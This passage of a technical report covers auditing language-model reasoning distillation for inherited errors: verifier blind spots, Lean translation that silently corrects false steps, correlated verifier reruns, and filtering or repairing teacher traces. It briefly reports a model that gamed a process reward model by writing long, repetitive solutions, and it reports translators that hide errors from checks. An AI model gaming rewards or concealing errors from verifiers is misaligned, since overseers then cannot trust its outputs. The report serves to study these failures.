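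These findings don't contradict the other two studies, because Gorbett and colleagues' experiment could not measure a model's tendency to accept its own errors. It used fixed claims that none of the models had written. Together, the three studies suggest that an unrelated verifier avoids that tendency but still makes many mistakes common to language models.

#### Agreement and surprise as warning signs

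Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, each must be wrong about one of them. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

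Checking for contradictions is less useful against a false rule that a model applies consistently. A model that simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits would accept "12/24 equals 1/4" and reject "12/24 does not equal 1/4". Two models that used this rule would both be wrong, but they would agree with each other and neither would contradict itself.

A second model can also quickly flag possible errors without writing a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model's answer was under another. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this measure detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairs of similar-sized models from different families worked well there. On GSM8K, the pairs shown in the main results reached only 0.65 to 0.70.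 Those scores are high enough to help decide which traces to examine first, but not to judge a step.

#### Choosing among models

An auditor should check a candidate verifier's training history as well as its name, because a model from another company may have been trained on the teacher's traces or labels. A history with no known link to the teacher makes a shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the auditor should also compare how often each candidate misses false steps in the teacher's own traces.

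### What happens when the filter accepts the teacher's mistake

*What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a blind spot shared by teacher and verifier reaches the student. The models generate images. The teacher, Flow-GRPO, was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that draws a box around each object and compares the boxes' positions. If a prompt asks for a cup on top of a table, the program checks only that the cup's box is above the table's. The teacher often draws objects like the cup floating in the air, and the program accepts them.

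The researchers then used the same kind of program to filter images for training a student. Of the 1,000 training prompts, 119 asked for one object on top of another. Google's Gemini model judged that the object was floating in 40 of the 119 teacher images that the program had accepted.

The main experiment varied the source of these 119 images and the verifier. The images came from either the teacher or the student's original model, which rarely made this mistake. The verifier was either the box program or a split verifier, in which an object detector had to find both objects and Gemini had to confirm that they touched. Wang and colleagues then tested the students on 200 new prompts that required contact. The student scored 94.0% on this test before training, and the teacher scored 77.3%.

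With the teacher's images, students scored 84.2% after filtering by the box program and 89.9% after filtering by the split verifier, a gain of 5.7 points. With the original model's images, switching to the split verifier made almost no difference (−0.2 points). The box program was therefore harmful only when the teacher made the error that the program accepted. Another teacher, Qwen-Image, rarely drew floating objects, and its students scored 96.7% with the box program and 95.3% with no filter.

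To see how the harm grows, the researchers replaced some of the good images with floating ones that the box program had accepted.

| Share of the 119 images replaced | Share of all 1,000 images | Student's score on contact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.9% |
| 28% | 3.3% | 84.1% |
| 55% | 6.5% | 81.8% |
| 82% | 9.8% | 76.1% |

The score fell by 13.8 points when accepted errors made up 9.8% of the training images. On a separate test of positions and counting, the same replacements changed the score by −1.0 to +0.5 points. A developer who looked only at that test would have missed the drop.

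The result held for a second student with a different architecture, which gained 7.3 points from the split verifier. It still rests on three runs per condition, and people did not rate the images. The split verifier both dropped the box rule and added a contact check, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

#### What carries over to written reasoning

The mechanism should carry over to ordinary distillation, which trains the student on whatever passes the filter. The closest parallel pairs a teacher like DeepSeek-R1, whose reward in mathematics depended on the final answer, with a filter that also checks only the final answer.

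The size of the effect may be quite different for reasoning errors. A floating object is a visible fault in a single image, while a false rule may appear in one step of a long trace and lead to different results in different problems. Wang and colleagues also had a second verifier that could detect the fault, and there may be no such verifier for a subtle reasoning error.

Their design would work for text. A developer could take traces from a teacher that strikes digits and a teacher that doesn't, filter each set once with a verifier that accepts digit-striking and once with one that rejects it, and train a student on each of the four resulting sets. If the shared blind spot matters, switching to the verifier that rejects digit-striking should reduce the error mainly in students of the teacher that makes it.

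### Checks that do not rely on a model's verdict

Calculation, running code, formal proof and expert review each confirm something different. The first three can avoid a model's blind spots because they follow fixed rules, while expert review relies on a person's judgment.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The equation holds | The reason for it, or whether it answers the question |
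| Running code | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected output itself |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its premises | The translation of the step or question |
| Expert review | A qualified person judged the step sound | Anything that person overlooked or misunderstood |

A program can check whether two fractions are equal by cross-multiplying, without a reference answer. It rejects 12/24 = 1/4, because 12 × 4 is 48 and 24 × 1 is 24. Like a final-answer check, though, it accepts 16/64 = 1/4 however the student got there.

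Running code can test the rule itself, but the auditor has to suspect the rule first. For digit-striking, the auditor can write the rule as a short program and run it on a broad range of fractions. The auditor should not leave the programming to the student, because a student that strikes digits might write a function that does the same. The code would then run without errors and return 1/4 for 12/24, as the trace does.

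A misread question can go unnoticed in the same way. If the question asks how much water is gone and the student works out how much is left, it may also write a program that returns the amount left. The program then confirms the wrong answer. A test written by someone who had read only the question would catch the mistake.

#### When a translation repairs or hides the error

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of the four, but only for the formal statement. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small trusted program checks every inference. The student's step first has to be translated into Lean, usually by a language model.

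Translating a reasoning step into Lean can turn a false step into a true statement. If the translation is 12/24 = 1/4 with no number type specified, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder. Both sides become 0, and Lean accepts a proof that they are equal. If the translation specifies rational numbers, Lean can prove that the statement is false.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent correction" for cases where a student's step is invalid but its translation into Lean is provable. In one example, the translator Kimina treated x as a natural number in a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept the step's false conclusion.

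One experiment measured this problem using 12,784 steps from correct solutions in ProcessBench. GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it invalid. Eight translators converted both versions into Lean, and another model searched for a proof of each translated statement and of its negation. If that model finds a valid proof of a translated altered step, the translator almost certainly changed the step's meaning, although about 2% of the alterations left the step valid.

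All four specialized translators often silently corrected errors. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did so most often on the three harder problem sets. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues think that training translators to produce provable statements teaches them to repair errors. Those repairs make a translator worse for an audit, which depends on preserving the errors.

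The researchers also excluded 2,298 of the 15,082 original steps (15%) as unverifiable because they only defined something or assigned a value. A misreading can easily enter at such a step. If the student writes "let x be the amount left" when the question asks how much is gone, every later step can still pass.

Asking a model to write complete Lean proofs alongside its reasoning can reduce coverage much further. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), this approach earned the reward for a verified proof only 13.77% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder one. The proofs that passed were often a single automatic command with little connection to the model's written steps.

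#### A system tested on real mistakes

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a step-by-step formal checker in a university linear algebra course. Students write proofs in ordinary English and mathematics. Language models split the text into small claims, translate them into Lean and try to prove them. The system then translates each Lean claim back into English so the student can see what it checked.

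The evaluation covered 137 proofs from 23 sessions. Experts who knew the course judged the students' steps and the system's translations.

| Experts' judgment of the step | Steps | Mistranslated | Wrong verdicts on the other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 40 of 1,020 rejected |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 | 1 of 95 accepted |

When the translation was faithful, the system accepted only one wrong step, which it had classified as a repetition of a known fact and therefore did not check. But it mistranslated nearly one in five wrong steps, compared with about one in 58 correct ones. In 12 cases, the translator fixed a small error, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, because Lean would otherwise have rejected the statement.

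The miss rate is therefore 1% for the faithfully translated steps, but it would be 20% (23 of 117) if the calculation included the 22 mistranslated steps and Lean accepted them all. Occasional false alarms also add up over a whole proof. The system flagged an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and called another four incomplete.

LeanSide covers a narrow range of problems. The researchers prepared a library of supporting results for the course's 14 questions, and the system often failed on valid steps that used an unexpected approach. The study tested proofs written by people, so it doesn't show how the checker would perform on a language model's longer traces or on errors copied from a teacher.

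#### Checking the translation

Other systems, such as *HERMES* (2025), use a language model to check for mistranslations. The model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and judges whether it matches the original step. This can catch an accidental change, but it will miss the error if the model misreads the step the same way each time.

LeanSide relies on the person who wrote the proof to compare its steps with their translations. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps, although they sometimes missed one that the system had marked as correct. An auditor cannot rely on the author this way when the author is a language model that may have copied a misreading from its teacher.

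The formal version of the question needs checking as well. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives faulty translations of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". In the original theorem, a single point has a value at least as large as every other. The reversed version requires only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as large, which is trivial because each point can serve as its own example. Lean can verify a proof of this weaker statement without revealing that it differs from the original theorem.

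It is safer to have an expert, or a model unrelated to the teacher, translate the question before seeing the student's trace. A second translator can then convert the steps, with instructions to preserve errors. The auditor can test this second translator beforehand on deliberately false steps. *Safe* (2025) has the translator label steps that need no check or that Lean may be unable to handle. An auditor should count those steps as unchecked, not as correct.

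#### What experts add

Experts can notice a misread question, an unjustified assumption or a false rule that happens to give the right number. They can also judge medical and other factual claims that no formal system covers. They are the most flexible check, but they are slow and can disagree, as the two clinicians in the medical audit sometimes did.

Experts also need enough context to know what a step means. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a textbook exercise whose symbols are defined only earlier in the book. Ambiguities like this led both models and human annotators to misjudge whether a formal statement matched the original. A reviewer should receive the full question, the relevant definitions, the earlier steps and the sources for any factual claims. A reviewer who works out what the question asks before reading the trace may also more easily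 spot a misreading that is fluently written.

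## Combine the checks and estimate what remains

A final-answer check, a step-level verifier and an expert miss different errors and differ greatly in cost. It makes sense to run the cheapest check on everything and save the expensive ones for the traces that pass it. An auditor can work in this order:

1. Compare the final answer of every trace with a reference answer.
2. Run a step-level verifier on the traces with right answers.
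3. Have an independent reviewer read a random sample of the traces that both checks accepted. The reviewer can be an expert, or a model with no known link to the teacher or the verifier.
4. Test the whole sequence with planted errors. The auditor mixes faulty traces in with the student's at the start and counts how many come out accepted at the end.

Some of the planted errors should leave the final answer correct. If they all changed it, the answer check would catch every one, and the test would not measure how well the verifier works.

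### A worked example

Suppose a student writes 1,000 traces. Of these, 300 have wrong answers, and 200 of those contain an error inherited from the teacher. The other 700 have right answers, and 150 of them contain an inherited error. The answer check therefore catches 200 of the 350 inherited errors, or 57%.

The verifier then checks the 700 traces with right answers. If the 550 without an inherited error are sound and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of them, it raises 55 false alarms. The table compares a verifier that finds 60% of the inherited errors with one that finds only 30% because it shares a blind spot with the teacher.

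| | Answer check alone | Plus a verifier that finds 60% | Plus a verifier that finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited errors the verifier adds | – | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms the verifier adds | – | 55 | 55 |
| Precision of the verifier's flags | – | 62% | 45% |
| All flagged traces | 300 | 445 | 400 |
| Flagged traces with an inherited error | 200 (67%) | 290 (65%) | 245 (61%) |
| Accepted traces | 700 | 555 | 600 |
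| Accepted traces with an inherited error | 150 (21.4%) | 60 (10.8%) | 105 (17.5%) |

The shared blind spot is easy to overlook in these totals because it lowers overall precision only from 65% to 61%. But it raises the number of inherited errors among the accepted traces from 60 to 105. An auditor who sees 100 flags from the verifier instead of 145 might conclude that the student reasons better.

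The 300 traces with wrong answers also need more work, because a wrong answer doesn't show which step is faulty. The auditor can't tell which 200 of them contain the teacher's error, and in some, a separate slip by the student may have changed the answer. To identify the teacher's false rule, someone still has to check the steps in at least a sample of them.

### Estimate the errors that got through

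If the reviewer reads 100 of the 555 accepted traces and misses nothing, about 11 should contain an inherited error. Finding 11 in 100 gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 19%, or 35 to 103 of the 555 traces. With the weaker verifier, the reviewer would find 17 or 18 in 100, for a range of about 12% to 27%. The two ranges overlap, so 100 traces may be too few to tell a good verifier from a poor one. Reading four times as many would roughly halve the width of each range.

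Reviewers miss errors too. If planted errors show that the reviewer catches 80% of them, the auditor should divide the observed rate by 0.8.

The verifier's miss rate on planted errors gives a second estimate. Suppose the verifier misses 40% of planted errors, and the auditor confirms 90 of its flags on the student's traces. Those 90 are about 60% of the inherited errors, which implies a total of about 150, with about 60 still undetected.

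This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to catch than the inherited ones. If the verifier misses 40% of planted errors but 70% of inherited ones, it finds 45 of 150 inherited errors, and the calculation gives 30 undetected errors instead of 105. The auditor needs both tests because a reviewer checking the random sample would find errors in about 17% of the accepted traces, rather than the predicted 5%, and so reveal the mistake.

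### Why running a verifier again helps less than expected

An auditor might try to catch the remaining errors by running the verifier several times and rejecting a trace if any run rejects it. If each of three runs independently misses 40% of the errors, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, get past all three. In the worked example, about 10 of the 150 errors in traces with right answers would remain.

But some errors are much harder to catch than others. A verifier might nearly always catch a slip in multiplication but nearly always accept struck digits. If one run misses a particular error with probability m, then k runs all miss it with probability mᵏ, and the share of errors that survive is the average of mᵏ over all errors.

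A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how m varies. Its density is proportional to

m^(a−1) (1 − m)^(b−1),

and its average is a/(a + b). For Beta(0.4, 0.6), the average miss rate is still 40%. But the verifier misses about 30% of the errors less than a tenth of the time, and about 13% of them more than nine tenths of the time.

An error survives the first run with probability m, so the density among the survivors is the original density multiplied by m. This turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b), with an average of (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). In other words, the errors left after one run are the ones the verifier tends to miss. The first run misses 40% of the errors, the second misses 1.4/2 = 70% of those that remain, and the third misses 2.4/3 = 80%. Altogether, three runs miss

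0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4%.

That leaves about 34 of the 150 errors, not 10.

| Runs | Errors missed if runs are independent | Errors missed if m follows Beta(0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 11.2% |

Meanwhile, false alarms add up. If each run independently rejects 10% of the sound traces, three runs reject 27%, or 149 of the 550.

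#### Theory and simulation

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) used the same Beta calculation to work out the general theory of such series of checks. The results are mathematical, and Han tested them only on simulated data.

Errors that the verifier never catches will remain however many times it runs. If 15 of the 150 errors in the worked example were of this kind, the auditor could not get the number of remaining errors below 15 by rerunning it.

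Extra checks can make the accepted set worse, because sound traces also differ in how often they pass. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are initially right, and a single check accepts on average 67% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass every check rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20, because the later checks remove right answers faster than the wrong answers that usually pass.

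Han also shows how to measure the problem with just two verdicts on each of a set of known errors. Let M₁ be the share of verdicts that accept an error, and M₂ the share of errors accepted both times. The correlation between the two verdicts is

(M₂ − M₁²) / (M₁(1 − M₁)).

If a verifier accepts an average of 40% of the errors per run and accepts 28% of them in both of two runs, the correlation between runs is (0.28 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.5. Another run is worth doing when the correlation is near zero, while a high correlation is a reason to look for a different kind of check. The errors have to come from the student's own traces, since a verifier may handle mistakes from other sources differently. Jin and colleagues found such a difference when models judged their own errors.

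Two verdicts are not enough to find errors that the verifier never catches. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could barely distinguish errors missed every time from those missed 97% of the time, but 50 verdicts could distinguish them.

*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulates a majority vote over five verdicts, with several kinds of dependence between them. A single verdict had a balanced accuracy of 66.1%. Five independent verdicts raised this to 77.1%, but five with a common cause in the prompt raised it only to 71.2%. When the errors were deliberately aligned, the vote did slightly worse than a single verdict, at 64.9%.

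#### Measurements on real models

Measurements also show strong correlation between verifier errors, though they don't cover repeated step-level checks of one trace. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined sets of eight answers that a small Qwen2.5 model gave to the same question. The correlation between the verifier's errors within a set was 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero where the verifier only had to ignore differences in formatting, and 0.38 to 0.69 where it had to interpret fractions, roots and other structured answers.

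Using many models doesn't necessarily solve this. Han cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often gpt-4o-mini accepts wrong solutions to GSM8K problems when it can't see the reference answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. Better students probably make subtler mistakes, so a verifier's miss rate on an early student may be far too low an estimate for a later one.

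On hard competition problems, replacing gpt-4o-mini with the more expensive gpt-4.1 cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from 42% to about 5%. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues then used a cheap verifier, gpt-4o-mini, to check a 7-billion-parameter student's answers. A stronger model replaced the answers that the verifier rejected, and the student was trained on the replacements. Over several rounds, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The round-by-round figures come from one training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling. Without reference answers or an independent sample, the operator would not have noticed the gap.

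In a separate simulation, four verifiers with unrelated blind spots cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Training on the errors found in a random audit of 40% of the items cut it only to 22%. A random sample is therefore better for estimating the remaining errors than for removing them. These percentages depend on the design of the simulation and don't predict the effect on language models.

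### Discard or repair the teacher's trace

Once an auditor confirms that a student's error came from the teacher, the next step is to look for the same false rule in the traces the student trained on. The developer can then discard the affected traces or repair them. Discarding is safer when many flags are false alarms, because losing a sound trace usually does little harm, while repairing one by mistake can introduce a new error.

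*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) compared both options. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, worked on 2,500 competition problems. A tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a reference solution for each one. When the teacher got stuck or went wrong, the tutor cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph, added a hint in the teacher's style and let the teacher continue. The finished trace contained neither the discarded text nor any discussion of it.

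They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter student on three versions of the data:

| Training traces | Number | Accuracy on AIME | Average proof score, out of 7 | Proofs scoring at least 6, out of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Only those that succeeded without help | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Repaired where necessary | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Discarding failed traces improved the proofs slightly and left AIME accuracy about the same. Repairing the traces gave better results on both, but the repaired set was also more than twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trace quality. The graders scored only the students' final proofs, not the reasoning before them. The results show that repair can make a student more capable, but they don't show that it removes inherited errors.

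The quality of a repair depends on who makes it. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes the corrections, and problems it can't solve drop out of the training set. If the teacher simplifies fractions by striking shared digits, that would mostly remove problems like 12/24, where striking gives the wrong answer, and keep those like 16/64, where it gives the right one. Repairing this teacher's traces requires a reference solution or a model that marks the rule as wrong.

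Showing the repairer the answer is also risky because traces written toward a known answer can teach a student to skip the derivation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* recommends withholding the answer where possible, or at least telling the model to derive the result first. It also reports that a small sample of a teacher's traces predicts how harmful this habit will be, so a developer can screen a teacher before training the student.

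### Correct from the first wrong step

If the student wrote the flagged trace, the developer can keep the correct opening steps and train the student to continue differently from there. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* found that a teacher continuing a flawed trace often follows the student's mistake, so the developer has to cut the trace before the error.

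In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) built a training method around this cut and tested it on faults in ventilation systems, respiratory diagnoses and insider-trading cases. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes each step in a fixed format that names the evidence, the rule applied and the result. A much larger Qwen model, given the correct conclusion and a set of expert rules, labels each step as verified, violated or unresolved. Training starts at the first violation, and only if every earlier step is verified. The student first learns from repaired endings, then writes its own and is rewarded for sound steps and a correct conclusion.

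The table gives averages over the three fields. A trace counts as fully verified only if every step passes.

| Training | Fully verified traces | Right conclusions | Right conclusions that rest on a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's traces | 52.6% | 68.2% | 19.1% |
| Teacher corrects the student's whole trace | 59.7% | 72.9% | 15.7% |
| Same rewards as CausalOPD, applied to the whole trace | 64.4% | 77.1% | 9.2% |
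| CausalOPD | 83.2% | 88.6% | 4.4% |
| CausalOPD, but the teacher judges steps without the expert rules | 60.7% | 73.9% | 15.8% |

The last row matters most for inherited errors. Without the expert rules, the method did hardly better than ordinary correction by the teacher, so choosing where to cut helps only if the judgment behind that choice is reliable. Cutting at random recovered just 41% of the gain from cutting at the first wrong step.

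The first column may overstate CausalOPD's improvement, because a trace fails if any step is unresolved, and the method trains students to write steps that the rules cover. The last column counts only confirmed violations and still shows a large improvement. Human raters agreed with the automatic judgments on 91% to 92% of a sample. But the method needs a curated set of rules and a rigid format, so it may work less well for free-form mathematics. Zhang and colleagues did not plant an error in the teacher.

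### Filter by steps and answers together

A developer can also apply both checks before training and keep only the traces that pass both. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared this combined filter with an answer check alone. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. In addition to checking the answer, the combined filter recalculated arithmetic and checked for contradictory values and impossible quantities, such as a negative number of people.

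| Filter | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Right answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500. GSM8K accuracy peaked in the third round with the answer filter, but was still rising in the fifth with the stricter filter.

This is good evidence that the stricter filter helped, but it shows less clearly why. The filter rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers, and Zhang describes the rejected ones as lucky guesses. That share seems too high, since Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in only 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. Many of the rejected solutions may have been sound. The filter is also lenient in places, because it accepts a solution if 80% of the calculations it can read are correct, so a solution can pass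 with one wrong calculation in five.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a PRM to choose among attempts during reinforcement learning. Their method, PROF, keeps the attempts with right answers that have the highest average step scores. It also keeps enough attempts with wrong answers to balance them, chosen either at random or for their low step scores.

In a sample from a 7-billion-parameter model, Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.3% of the solutions with right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would remove. By these figures, about 18% of the kept solutions were still flawed, and the filter discarded about 44% of the sound ones.

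Training with PROF raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests to 51.7%, compared with 49.9% for training on answers alone. Claude found flaws in 6% of the PROF-trained model's correct answers, compared with 8% for the model trained on answers alone. Adding the PRM's score directly to the reward lowered accuracy to 47.3%, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar case in which rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in a PRM's reward. A PRM therefore seems safer as a filter than as part of the reward, but neither use would remove an error that the PRM accepts.

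### Retest for the original error

After retraining, the auditor should measure the original error again, using the same kinds of question and enough sampled outputs to detect it at the rate that matters. Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that the error is gone, and neither does removing a known cause. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, most of the rise in flagged steps remained after the researchers removed the traces written toward a known answer.

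Retraining the student from its state before distillation is safer, since even a rare remaining error can spread again under reverse KL. The objective also matters if the teacher still makes the error. In tests by Li and colleagues, an objective with only 5% forward KL passed the error on.

The way a developer picks the final version of the student can also hide a failed repair. Li and colleagues examined 13 groups of saved models, each containing at least one healthy and one failing model. Choosing by the quality of the readable outputs picked a failing model in 62% of the groups, about twice the rate expected by chance. Counting unreadable outputs as zero never picked a failing model. The percentages are rough because there were only 13 groups, but the retest should count every output, including unreadable ones.

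The auditor should also test for new errors. When Rajput and colleagues trained small student models on a stronger model's corrections, the students got worse with every teacher tested, and some eventually stopped giving usable answers.

### No direct comparison of the two checks

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that plants a reasoning error in a teacher, trains a student on that teacher and compares a final-answer check with a step-level check on the student's traces. Three studies come close:

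| Study | Planted or known fault in a separate teacher | Trains a student | Compares checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *ErrOPD* | Yes, in lists and database queries | Yes | No, it compares training objectives |
| Zhang, on self-improvement | No, the model learns from itself | Yes | Yes, as filters for training data |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, on image generation | Yes, floating objects | Yes | Yes, but neither checks written reasoning |

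A researcher could fill this gap by planting a false rule in one teacher, distilling one student from that teacher and another from a clean teacher, and running both checks on the students' traces. Measurements would then replace the worked example's invented numbers for how many inherited errors change the answer and what share of the errors that don't change it each verifier finds.
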